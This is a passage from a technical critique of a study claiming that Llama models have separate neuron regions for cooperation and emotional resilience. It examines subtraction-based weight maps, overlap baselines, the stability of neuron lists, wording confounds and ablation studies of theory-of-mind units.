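The earlier work, *The Geometry of Concepts* by Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025, preprint 2024), studies sparse autoencoder features in a single model, Gemma-2-2b. Each feature is a direction, and Li and colleagues asked whether features that are active in the same texts also point in similar directions.

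They took about 16,000 features from layer 12 and ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens. For every pair of features, they counted how often both were active in the same block. They then sorted the features into two or three groups using only these counts, not the directions. One group was mostly active on computer code and mathematics. With three groups, another was more active on short messages and dialogue, and the third on scientific papers.

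To compare the groups with the directions, they used two tests:

- They sorted the features again, this time by direction alone, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels.
- They trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of a classifier trained on random directions.

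These results are strong evidence against chance, but they don't mean that the groups match almost perfectly. With thousands of features, shuffled labels give nearly the same agreement every time, so even a modest match would be many standard deviations above the shuffled average. Chen and colleagues have no comparable test for their clusters or maps.

But the lobes correspond to broad kinds of text. The study does not separate one social ability from another, and because it examined only one model, it cannot show that lobes become clearer as models get larger. Li and colleagues call their brain analogy playful and imprecise.

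Closeness also has a different meaning in the two studies. The angle between two directions stays the same when the numbers in both are reordered in the same way. Cosine similarity measures this angle, and is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. For (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0), it is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 0.96. Swapping the first and last numbers gives (0, 4, 3) and (0, 3, 4), and the similarity is still 0.96. Features at a small angle also have similar effects on the next part of the model that uses the activations. In a weight matrix, by contrast, swapping two distant columns changes which columns are neighbours. So evidence that features form lobes does not support claims about regions on a weight map.

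### Why a bigger matrix can give a denser map

A larger model could have a denser-looking map simply because it has larger matrices. Suppose the matrix is the down-projection and that Chen and colleagues selected whole blocks of 256 × 256 weights, as their description suggests. The 70B model then has four times as many blocks to draw. Here is what happens if each ability keeps its top 5 percent of blocks and shares 80 percent of them with the other ability (both percentages are invented):

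| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of matrix | 4,096 × 14,336 | 8,192 × 28,672 |
| Blocks on the map | 16 × 56 = 896 | 32 × 112 = 3,584 |
| Blocks kept for each ability | 45 | 179 |
| Blocks left after the subtraction | 9 | 36 |
| Blocks left, as a share of the map | 1% | 1% |

The abilities are equally separate in the two models, but the 8B model's map has 9 marks and the 70B model's has 36. If the maps were drawn at the same size, the 70B model's marks would be smaller and closer together. The counts would be the same for the other two matrices in a Llama feed-forward block, which have the same dimensions in reverse order.

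The share of the map left after the subtraction would be more informative than the number of marks. If the abilities shared only 60 percent of their top blocks in the 70B model, 72 blocks would be left, or 2 percent of the map. The overlap between the two lists (their intersection divided by their union) would be 0.43 instead of 0.67. If both models had the same cut-off, that would be some evidence that the two abilities' top-scoring blocks differ more in the larger model. Chen and colleagues do not report the overlap.

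"Densely packed" might also mean that the marks lie close together, wherever they are on the map. That depends on the order of the hidden units, which is arbitrary and determines which scores are averaged together. For example, if four hidden units have scores of 9, 1, 8 and 2, and we average them in blocks of two, both blocks average 5. If we reorder the units as 9, 8, 1 and 2, the blocks average 8.5 and 1.5. With a cut-off of 6, the first order has no high-scoring region and the second has one, although the model is the same. The outputs of the down-projection have no natural order either, although reordering them requires matching changes throughout the model.

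Someone could therefore create a dense region by sorting the units by their scores before drawing the map, or break one up just as easily. This means the density of marks on these maps doesn't measure how separate two abilities are.

Specialised units do seem to be scattered in practice. Armstrong and colleagues looked for units selective for English, Spanish, Chinese or computer code, and found at least one in every group of 128 neighbouring units in all three of their models. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) likewise found that the final-layer units most important for rare words are not clustered, although they work together.

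### Models in which position does matter

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) trained *TopoLM* so that neighbouring units would behave alike. They gave each unit a place on a two-dimensional sheet and trained the model to predict the next token, as usual, but added a penalty when nearby units responded differently. Units that responded to similar kinds of text formed clusters, which resembled those in the language areas of the human brain.

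*TopoNets* (2025) describes a way of doing this with an ordinary weight matrix. Each output unit gets one place on the sheet, and all its incoming weights are stacked there. For example, a layer with 4,096 outputs could become a 64 × 64 sheet. SocialEval's maps instead put inputs along one side of the matrix and outputs along the other, so a mark shows a group of connections and no unit has a single place on the map. *Topoformer* (2025) adds spatial constraints to the attention part of a transformer, and these also produce organised regions.

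One could still shuffle the units in a model like TopoLM, but their original order has meaning because training included a penalty that pushed nearby units to respond alike. For such models, it would make sense to ask whether a larger one has denser or more compact regions. Llama-3.1 was trained without this penalty.

### Does specialisation increase with size?

Two models are too few to establish a trend, even with a perfect measure of separation. Llama-3.1-8B and 70B differ in width and accuracy. They also differ in depth, so single-layer maps from the two models may come from quite different stages of processing. Nor does the comparison measure how much the result would vary if the same model were trained again. SocialEval already tested Qwen-2.5 in four sizes, from 7B to 72B, and repeating the neuron analysis on those models would have been a natural next step.

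Armstrong and colleagues compared three sizes, and their results for languages and code depend on the measure. They counted a unit as selective if more than 60 percent of its activity was for one of English, Spanish, Chinese or code. They also measured how much worse the model predicted text in each of these after losing its most selective 2 percent of units, beyond the effect of losing random ones:

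| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective units | 1.14% | 0.65% | 0.84% |
| Added prediction error | 1.82 nats | 2.19 nats | 3.37 nats |

A nat is a unit of prediction error on a logarithmic scale. An increase of 1.82 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1/6 of the probability it did before, and an increase of 3.37 means about 1/29. Error on the other three kinds of text barely changed.

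Armstrong and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more heavily on their selective units without having proportionally more of them. However, the three models come from three different companies. Much of the rise in damage also comes from Chinese text in Mistral-7B, where the damage was 8.58 nats. The other three kinds of text in that model average about 1.6 nats, below the smallest model's average across all four kinds. This pattern looks more like a peculiarity of how Mistral handles Chinese than an effect of size.

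Their contrast between languages and academic subjects may tell us more about cooperation and emotional resilience. They suggest that models form separate units when training texts use different tokens, as Chinese and English do, while subjects discussed in the same language share units. Cooperation and emotional resilience are much more like two subjects than two languages, so they may share units too. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found distinct neurons for language and for formal, social and physical reasoning in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, but SocialEval's questions about both abilities would probably count as social reasoning.

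The best evidence on model size comes from Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, who studied language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They looked for "Rosetta Neurons", hidden units that behave alike in independently trained models, by running the same roughly 10 million tokens of text through two models and comparing the activations of every unit in one with those of every unit in the other. Two units counted as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. Untrained networks had very few matches and showed no trend with size, so having more units to choose from does not explain the result.

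The number of Rosetta Neurons grew in proportion to the total number of hidden units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Llama-3.1-70B has five times as many hidden units as the 8B model. If the same rule held for these models, the 70B model would have 2.2 to 3.1 times as many Rosetta Neurons, but their share of all hidden units would be 45 to 62 percent of the share in the 8B model.

Dravid and colleagues also found that Rosetta Neurons become more selective as models get larger. In the Pythia family, their outgoing weights increasingly favoured a small set of tokens, while the remaining units stayed unselective. One unit in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters distinguished JavaScript from other programming languages almost perfectly. So there is good evidence that some units specialise more in larger models, even though most still serve several purposes. However, the method would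 miss specialised units that are unique to one model, because it only finds units with a counterpart in another.

Results from the Pythia models give some support to the idea behind SocialEval's size claim, but not for social abilities. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of texts and the same number of tokens, so differences between them are much easier to attribute to size. In the larger models, the texts that activated Rosetta Neurons most strongly included a larger share of code and mathematics and a smaller share of general prose and conversation.

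## Would the maps look separate even if the abilities shared their neurons?

The maps would nearly always look separate, because the subtraction removes whatever the two abilities share. Even two lists of random numbers would produce maps with nothing in common. The only exception is two identical lists, which would leave both maps blank.

Suppose we keep the top 90 of the 896 blocks for each ability, and 80 of them are the same. The two lists contain 100 different blocks between them, so their overlap is 80/100, or 0.80. After the subtraction, each map shows 10 blocks, with none in common. Other amounts of sharing give maps that look just as separate:

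| Blocks the lists share | Overlap before subtraction | Blocks on each map | Overlap between the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (about what two random lists would share) | 0.05 | 81 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.33 | 45 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 10 | 0 |
| 89 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |

The overlap before subtraction would show how much the abilities share. Chen and colleagues don't state their cut-off, so a reader can't calculate that overlap by counting the marks on the map. If they kept 90 blocks and 10 were left after subtraction, for example, 80 were shared. A sparse map like the 8B model's therefore suggests a lot of sharing, unless they kept very few blocks to begin with.

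### Two maps from one ability

Even the few blocks left on each map may not reflect any difference between the abilities. Two random halves of the cooperation questions, treated as two abilities, would produce slightly different average activations by chance, and therefore slightly different rankings. The subtraction would then remove everything the rankings have in common and leave two "isolated" regions, one for each half of the same ability.

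Blocks near the cut-off are the most likely to end up on these maps. A block far above it makes both lists despite some noise, and a block far below it makes neither. A block right at the cut-off has an even chance of making each list, so it has a 50 percent chance of making exactly one. The chance falls quickly with distance from the cut-off, measured here in standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in a half's average score):

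| Distance from the cut-off | Chance of being on exactly one list |
|---|---|
| 0 standard errors | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.3% |

If there are 18 blocks per standard error of score near the cut-off, noise alone would put about 10 blocks on each map, as many as in the example with 80 shared blocks. This estimate assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that the cut-off stays fixed.

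Noise could also produce marks that look like regions. If the matrix is the down-projection, the 16 blocks in a column of the 8B map all depend on the same 256 hidden units. If the average activation of those units happens to be higher in one half, all 16 scores rise together, and several blocks may cross the cut-off at once.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes the same problem in circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a model that matter most for a task. When researchers select the top-scoring parts, small fluctuations in the scores can make large differences to the circuit they find, and they seldom report how uncertain their results are.

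Neuroscientists ran into a version of this problem with brain scans. *An Antidote to the Imager's Fallacy* (De Hollander, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2014) discusses the mistake of concluding that only one region is involved in a task because its activity passes a statistical threshold and another region's does not, when the two might have almost the same activity. The mistake is easy to make. In *Confidence Intervals for fMRI Activation Maps*, 35 undergraduates were shown a thresholded brain map, and 83 percent inferred a difference between two places that the map could not support.

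*Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* recommends testing the difference directly. For SocialEval, that would mean comparing each hidden unit's activations on cooperation questions with its activations on resilience questions. With 14,336 units in a layer, a test with a 5 percent false positive rate would flag about 717 of them even if none differed. The comparison would therefore need a correction for the number of tests.

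### Baselines for the overlap

An overlap of 0.80 between cooperation and resilience means little until it is compared with the overlap between two random halves of the cooperation questions. If the halves also overlap by about 0.80, there is no sign that the abilities use different weights, but an overlap of 0.95 would be a sign that they do. The comparison has to use equal numbers of questions, with half of the cooperation set compared against half of the resilience set, because smaller samples are noisier and would lower the overlap even if the abilities used the same weights.

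Splitting the questions by script would be better, because questions from the same script share characters, events and vocabulary. If some were in each half, the halves would agree more than two independent samples of cooperation questions would.

Shuffling the ability labels estimates how often a gap this large would arise by chance. One pools the questions, assigns the labels "cooperation" and "resilience" at random, recalculates the overlap, and repeats the process many times. If only 10 of 1,000 shuffles give an overlap as low as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling within each script would also keep the scenes balanced.

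Han and colleagues ran a similar check on their reasoning tasks. They compared the overlap between tasks in the same domain with the overlap between tasks in different domains, then shuffled the assignment of tasks to domains 10,000 times. They repeated the comparison at four cut-offs, from the top 0.05 percent of positively scoring neurons to the top 5 percent.

Trying several cut-offs matters because overlap rises with the length of the lists, even when they are random. Two random lists that each contain 1 percent of the units have an expected overlap of about 0.005. This rises to about 0.05 at 10 percent, about 0.33 at 50 percent, and 1 when both lists contain every unit. A single cut-off can therefore make two abilities look more or less separate, and interpreting the overlap requires a baseline at the same cut-off. Brain researchers also have to choose a threshold, and *Go Figure* recommends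 showing results below it too, only more faintly. Maps of the weights just below SocialEval's cut-off would show whether a "resilience" weight had narrowly missed the cooperation list.

### How repeatable are lists of neurons?

The closest published test of SocialEval's method is a safety study, *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026). They looked for the weights involved in refusing harmful requests by taking those with the highest Wanda scores and excluding any that also scored highly on ordinary harmless instructions. They repeated this with ten sets of 128 harmful requests and refusals, in four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

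If the method finds a fixed "safety region", all ten lists should be nearly the same. Li and colleagues divided the number of weights on all ten lists by the number on at least one. Depending on the model and cut-off, the result was between 0.55 and 0.72 before the subtraction and between 0.25 and 0.37 after it. These are the figures for Llama-2-7B when the cut-off was the same for harmful and harmless text:

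| Weights kept | Overlap of ten lists before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Top 3% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Top 5% | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Top 6% | 0.68 | 0.35 |

This measure is strict because a weight missing from just one list counts as a disagreement. Any two of the lists would agree more than all ten do. One of the ten sets also came from a different source and lowered the agreement. Random lists would have almost no weights common to all ten, so the method finds something repeatable.

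We would expect the drop after subtraction if the most stable weights are the general-purpose ones. Suppose two samples of cooperation questions each produce a list of 90 blocks. The two lists share 80 blocks that are also on the resilience list, plus 5 of their remaining 10. The overlap between the samples is 85/95, or 0.89. Subtracting the resilience list removes the 80 stable blocks, and the overlap falls to 5/15, or 0.33. A map made by subtraction can therefore be much less reliable than the list it came from.

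A better importance score may not help. SNIP, which uses gradients to estimate the effect on the model's answer, did worse in the same test. Its overlaps were 0.28 to 0.46 before the subtraction and 0.15 to 0.26 after.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested a different method on Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 hidden units. They trained a classifier to predict from the units' activity whether the model's answers were right or made up, with a penalty that forced it to use very few units. They then retrained it on five bootstrap samples, which are random samples of the original data that repeat some items and leave out others.

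| Type of question | Units selected | Average overlap between bootstrap samples | Selected units that a second classifier also ranked at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web search | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The second classifier's penalty spreads weight over many units instead of concentrating it on a few. An overlap of 0.47 means two lists of ten would share six or seven units. Bootstrap samples share many items, so lists from two separate halves of the data would probably agree less.

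Cavus and colleagues blame correlated units. Of the 22 units selected across the three kinds of question, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 with at least one unselected unit. When several units carry the same information, the sparse classifier picks one of them more or less arbitrarily. SocialEval avoids this particular problem because it scores every weight separately, so two units that behave alike and have similar weights would both rank highly. The figures for safety weights are a better guide to how stable SocialEval's maps might be.

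The units on an unstable list may still have some effect on the model. When Cavus and colleagues set nine selected units to zero, accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. Zeroing random units from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent, so less than half of the small drop seems specific to the selected units.

*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) suggests that a short list of top units may leave out thousands that carry similar information. The researchers ranked the hidden units of Llama-2-7B by how well they indicated the answer in six language tasks, then predicted the answers using groups of 64 units from different places in the ranking. Accuracy fell only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest-ranked groups beat random guessing.

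Recording activity from more tokens per question could make the lists more useful. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored hidden units in Qwen3-4B by how consistently they contributed to their block's output while the model solved programming problems. After filtering out general-purpose units, they removed the top 1 percent in each feed-forward layer. This reduced accuracy on the problems from 82 to 3 percent when the scores used every token the model wrote, but only to 70 percent when they used just the first token of each answer. SocialEval's scores also come from one token per question, although the last token of a text probably holds more information than the first token of an answer.

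Some researchers now check stability as they select units. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which finds language-specific units, selects the units again on bootstrap samples and reports what share of the original list reappears. It also replaces units whose measured response is not reliably positive across the samples. Chen and colleagues could add this check without changing the rest of their procedure.

### Questions that name the ability

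Suppose the maps passed all these tests, and the maps from two halves of the cooperation questions matched each other much better than they matched the map from the resilience questions. The difference between the cooperation and resilience maps would be real, but it might only reflect how the questions were worded.

A teamwork question in SocialEval asks, "How does Jack cooperate with his teammate in considering their protective plants?" A stress-regulation question asks, "How does Aurora regulate stress and handle Twilight calmly?" Someone who knew nothing about social situations could tell these two apart by the words "cooperate" and "stress". The answers can contain such words too, as in a question about a character's optimism in front of a giant zombie, where two of the four options include "optimistic" or "optimistically".

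Naming the skill helps the ability test because it specifies which skill the model should look for. But it is a problem for the neuron analysis, because every cooperation input may contain words about working together and every resilience input may contain words about staying calm.

The model does seem sensitive to these words. Chen and colleagues found that, in questions Llama-3.1-8B got wrong, the words it attended to most were in options that matched the question in meaning, even when those options were incorrect.

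Results on safety weights suggest that Wanda-based maps also depend on a text's subject. Li and colleagues made separate lists of safety weights for five kinds of harmful request: cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence. The model's task was always to refuse. Yet in two Llama-2 models, the more similar two sets of requests were in meaning, the more their lists overlapped, with a correlation of 0.74 to 0.77. Five subjects make only ten pairs, so the exact figure is uncertain. With a method that selected hidden units instead of single weights, the correlation was only 0.12 to 0.28 in the models tested.

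Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that rephrasing the prompts for a task can change which circuit appears to perform it, because different templates tend to activate different circuits.

The t-SNE clusters have the same weakness, because their inputs also contain the words that identify the ability. They involve no subtraction, though, so they are not guaranteed to look separate.

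An easy way to measure how large the problem is would be to train a classifier that only counts words and test how often it identifies the ability in questions from new scripts. If it is nearly always right, vocabulary is enough to explain both the clusters and the maps.

Several changes to the inputs would then help to separate wording from ability:

- **Hide the name.** Replace both questions above with "What does the character say next?", so that only the answer shows the skill.
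- **Keep the question and change the answer.** SocialEval already has several wrong answers for each question. If the cooperation map looks the same with wrong answers, it reflects the question and not the skill in the reply.
- **Use minimal pairs.** Write two inputs that differ as little as possible. After a manager rejects a report, for instance, a character might say "We can fix this together" or "I can stay calm and fix this".
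- **Test on held-out scripts.** Choose units using some scripts, and check whether they still prefer the same ability in others. Units chosen for having the largest difference will have benefited from luck, so the difference should shrink on new scripts.

Combining these would give a fairly strong test. If units selected from the original cooperation questions also respond more to the cooperative line in minimal pairs from new scripts, the word "cooperate" cannot be the reason. Some difference in content will always remain, because a cooperative reply has to be about working with someone, but using many scenes and phrasings makes it less likely that one topic explains the result.

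### Subtraction as a way to find candidates

The best defence of the maps is that subtraction is a sensible first step towards a causal test. Removing all the top weights for an ability can damage the model's other abilities too, as Christ and colleagues found with maths. Subtracting the weights that another task also needs leaves a shorter list of candidates. Some will be there by chance, but a removal test can expose them. "Isolated" may also just describe this procedure, since Chen and colleagues say they isolate the regions using the set difference. But their conclusion that models form ability-specific partitions goes beyond describing the procedure.

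Wang and colleagues show how well the approach can work when a removal test follows. Without filtering, removing ten or more top units per layer severely damaged the model's output in general. They then excluded units that also scored highly on Wikipedia text, and removed the top 1 percent of what remained in each feed-forward layer. Perplexity rose by these amounts:

| Units removed | Programming problems | Maths problems | Wikipedia text |
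|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for programming | 77% | 24% | 3% |
| Selected for maths | 25% | 129% | 3% |

Removing each group of units did the most harm to its own subject, a pattern called a double dissociation. Wang and colleagues selected the units using the same programming and maths problems shown in the table, but the programming result also held on new problems. Removing the programming units cut accuracy on new programming problems from 84 to 1 percent, and on new maths problems from 87 to 75 percent.

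They also subtracted general text, whereas Chen and colleagues did not. This removes units that most tasks need, but it doesn't remove units just because programming and maths share them. Wei and colleagues, whose set-difference method Chen and colleagues used, likewise subtracted weights important for general instructions, and they searched over cut-offs from 0.1 to 90 percent. If Chen and colleagues were to subtract general text from both cooperation and emotional resilience, the two maps could overlap, and finding them separate would be evidence that the abilities differ.

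## Do stronger tests find neurons specific to social reasoning?

Several groups have used ablation to look for units specific to social reasoning. They found some, but ablating these units has smaller and less reliable effects than ablating units specific to language or mathematics, and searches using one popular method have mostly found none.

Most of this work is about *theory of mind*, or reasoning about what other people believe, want and feel. The standard test is a false-belief story. For example, a man leaves his keys in a bowl and goes out, and his flatmate moves them to a drawer. The test-taker has to say where the man will look first. Someone who tracks only the keys will say the drawer, but the correct answer is the bowl, where the man still believes they are. Theory of mind is close to perspective-taking, one of SocialEval's cooperation skills, so these studies are more relevant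 to cooperation than to emotional resilience.

### A method from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find the brain regions for an ability with a *localizer*, a comparison between two matched sets of inputs, only one of which requires the ability. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tried the same localizers on 18 language models, with ten in each experiment. To find language units, they compared 240 sentences with 240 strings of made-up words. They gave each unit a t-value, which is the difference between its average activations for the two sets, divided by the uncertainty in that difference. They then set the 1 percent of units with the highest t-values to zero.

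These units are the numbers that each layer passes on to the next, not hidden units. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 of them per layer, or 131,072 in total. Each one accumulates contributions from all the earlier layers, so setting it to zero is less targeted than silencing a hidden unit.

The language results were clear in all ten models. Given "The quick brown fox", the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B normally continues with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, it produced "of An O of An O of". Removing those units lowered its average score on three language benchmarks from 77 to 56 percent, while removing random units lowered it only to 76.

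For theory of mind, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared ten false-belief stories with ten false-photograph stories. A false-photograph story describes an outdated record, such as old novels that portray a country as rich after its economy has collapsed. Both kinds of story involve outdated information, but only the false-belief stories involve a mistaken person. The test questions came from ToMi, a set of short stories about objects that someone moves, with two possible answers each. These are the scores for seven of the ten models on the 231 false-belief questions:

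| Accuracy on false-belief questions, percent | Intact | Theory-of-mind units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 |

In the first four models, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores by about 15 points on average, and removing random units lowered them by about 6. AlKhamissi and colleagues count these four as having specialised units. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, removing random units did far more harm.

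Even the four positive cases are open to question. In Llama-2-13B, removing random units lowered accuracy on true-belief questions, where the character saw the object move, from 68 to 58 percent, while removing the theory-of-mind units left it at 70 percent. Averaged over true-belief and false-belief questions, the two removals did equal damage. A model that had only become more likely to name the object's current location would also do worse on false-belief questions and no worse on true-belief ones. After either removal, Phi-3.5-mini answered about 18 percent of false-belief questions and at least 97 percent of true-belief questions correctly, which seems to be an extreme case of this tendency.

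Ten stories of each kind is also very few for choosing among 131,072 units. Even if no unit really responded more strongly to false-belief stories, the top 1 percent would have t-values above about 2.5 by chance. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that they used only one theory-of-mind benchmark and no model above 13 billion parameters.

### The same method in larger models

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) addressed both limitations. They tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters and included instruction-tuned versions of both of SocialEval's Llama models. The researchers kept the same 20 stories but used three theory-of-mind benchmarks, with 231, 686 and 642 questions. They also looked for units involved in mathematical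 reasoning by comparing hard sums with easy ones.

Removing the top 1 percent of theory-of-mind units did not do significantly more harm than removing random units, drawn 15 times for each model. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units found with arithmetic lowered accuracy more than removing the units found with false-belief stories. A localizer for social reasoning should find units that matter more for social reasoning than an arithmetic localizer does, though the arithmetic localizer may have picked out useful units more reliably because it used 100 problems of each kind instead of ten.

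Jamaa and colleagues also removed the 1 percent of units with the lowest t-values. They describe these units as the least active, but the lowest t-values are large negative numbers, so the units responded much more to easy sums than to hard ones. Removing them did more harm on a mathematics benchmark than removing the top units, which surprised the researchers. A model may well need these units for mathematics, so they are a poor control, but this doesn't affect the comparison with random units.

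### Attribution patching

A localizer finds units that respond differently to two sets of inputs, whether or not the response affects the model's answer. Han and colleagues used *attribution patching*, which takes both into account. It works as follows:

1. Write pairs of similar inputs with different correct answers. If Ali just won a competition, he feels joyful, and if he just lost it, he feels sad.
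2. Run the model on both inputs and record the activation of every hidden unit at the last token before the answer.
3. Measure how much the model prefers the original answer, "joyful", to the alternative, "sad".
4. Calculate the gradient of this preference for each unit, which is how much the preference would change if the unit's activation rose slightly.
5. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the unit's two activations, and add up the results over all the pairs.

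For a single pair, the score of a unit is

(z_original − z_alternative) · ∂L/∂z

where z is the unit's activation and L is the preference. Here are three invented units:

| Unit | Activation, "won" | Activation, "lost" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Unit A's score of 1 means that changing its activation from 3 to 1 should lower the model's preference for "joyful" by about 1. Unit B responds most strongly to the difference between winning and losing, so a localizer would rank it first, but it has no effect on the answer. Unit C has the highest activation, so it would have the highest Wanda score if the outgoing weights were equal. It also affects the answer, but it does not distinguish winning from losing.

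Like other gradient scores, this one is only a straight-line estimate, so the top units still need a causal test.

Han and colleagues applied this method to 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. They used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, including the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. They kept only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly, so the scores reflect successful reasoning. For each task, they selected the highest-scoring 0.1 percent of hidden units, about 2,300 in the 70B Llama model. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they did not subtract one list from another, so the overlap between two tasks could range from none to complete.

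The lists for two tasks overlapped by 12.9 percent on average when the tasks were in the same domain, and by 3.0 percent when they were in different domains. Random lists of this length would overlap by about 0.05 percent, so even tasks in different domains share many more units than expected by chance.

Han and colleagues tested whether the units matter by taking the list from one task and disrupting those units while the model worked on another. Suppose the second task is to decide whether Ali is Wei's boss, given that Ali gives Wei orders. The researchers set the listed units to the activations they would have had if Ali *got* orders from Wei, and left the rest of the model alone. If the model then answers wrongly, it was relying on those units.

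This lowered accuracy by 25.9 points when both tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains. In Llama-3.1-70B, the drops were 18.2 and 2.8 points.

### Social reasoning is the weakest case

The averages are mostly about formal reasoning. Its 20 tasks form 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs, while the nine social tasks form only 36. The results for each domain are quite different:

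| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on its own tasks | Drop on other domains' tasks | Drop on its tasks from other domains' units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Disrupting the units for one social task lowered accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on the other social tasks and by 2.0 points on non-social tasks. Disrupting units from non-social tasks lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half the drop from disrupting social units.

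Neither difference was statistically significant for social reasoning (p = 0.074 and 0.146), although both were significant for the other three domains. The difference in overlap was significant for all four. Nine tasks may be too few to detect a modest effect, so these results don't show that the effect is absent. But the evidence for domain-specific units is weakest for social reasoning.

The overlap could also come from shared vocabulary, since social tasks mention people and feelings while physical tasks mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues checked this in two ways.

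GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters, does well on the language tasks but rarely gets both versions of a reasoning problem right (9 percent for social tasks, where guessing would give 25). When the overlap analysis was repeated on GPT-2, its units separated language from everything else but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. So the tasks' vocabulary alone does not produce the pattern in every model. However, GPT-2 tends to give the same answer to both versions of a problem, so it may not represent the meaning of these texts well enough to fairly test whether meaning explains the overlap.

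They also measured how similar the prompts were in wording and meaning, and grouped the tasks by these similarities instead of by shared units. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and about 0 is chance, grouping by shared units scored 0.78 and the best grouping by similarity scored 0.39. Being in the same domain still predicted more shared units after they controlled for similarity. The coefficient was 0.38 to 0.47 with three similarity measures, but 0.14 with the one that best captured the meaning of whole sentences. Similar meaning probably explains some of the overlap, but not all of it.

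In three of the nine social tasks, the two versions of a problem describe completely different scenes, so the scores for these tasks may partly reflect differences in subject matter. One pair contrasts a party that nobody came to with a night watching the northern lights.

### Why removal worked in one study and not in the other

Jamaa and colleagues and Han and colleagues had four models in common: Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B. The choice of models is therefore unlikely to explain why one group found units that matter for social reasoning and the other did not. The methods differ in nearly every other respect:

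| | Jamaa and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Numbers passed between layers | Hidden units |
| Share removed | 1% | 0.1% |
| Score | Difference in activation | Difference in activation times gradient |
| Inputs for finding social units | 10 stories of each kind | 204 to 2,000 pairs for each task |
| Tokens | Average over the whole input | Last token before the answer |
| Intervention | Set to zero | Swap in activations from the other version |
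| Comparison | Random or lowest-scoring units | Units from other domains' tasks |

Of the possible explanations, the choice of intervention has the best evidence, because Han and colleagues tried three kinds on the same units in Qwen2.5-32B. Swapping in activations from the other version lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 5.6 points, replacing them with their averages lowered it by 1.9, and setting them to zero lowered it by 1.5. Swapping does more damage because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer, while zeroing mainly takes evidence away. On a benchmark with 231 questions, a drop of 1.5 points is three or four answers, which Jamaa and colleagues could easily have missed. But even when Han and colleagues zeroed the social units, accuracy fell more on social tasks than on others (1.5 points against 0.6), so the choice of intervention doesn't fully explain why the two studies'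 results differ.

The false-photograph stories may also have cancelled out what the researchers were looking for. In an undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-14B solves false-belief problems and found a group of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that track whether an earlier description still matches the world. These heads matter for both beliefs and photographs. If other models work the same way, the heads that solve false-belief stories are equally active for false-photograph stories, and a localizer that compares the two will miss them.

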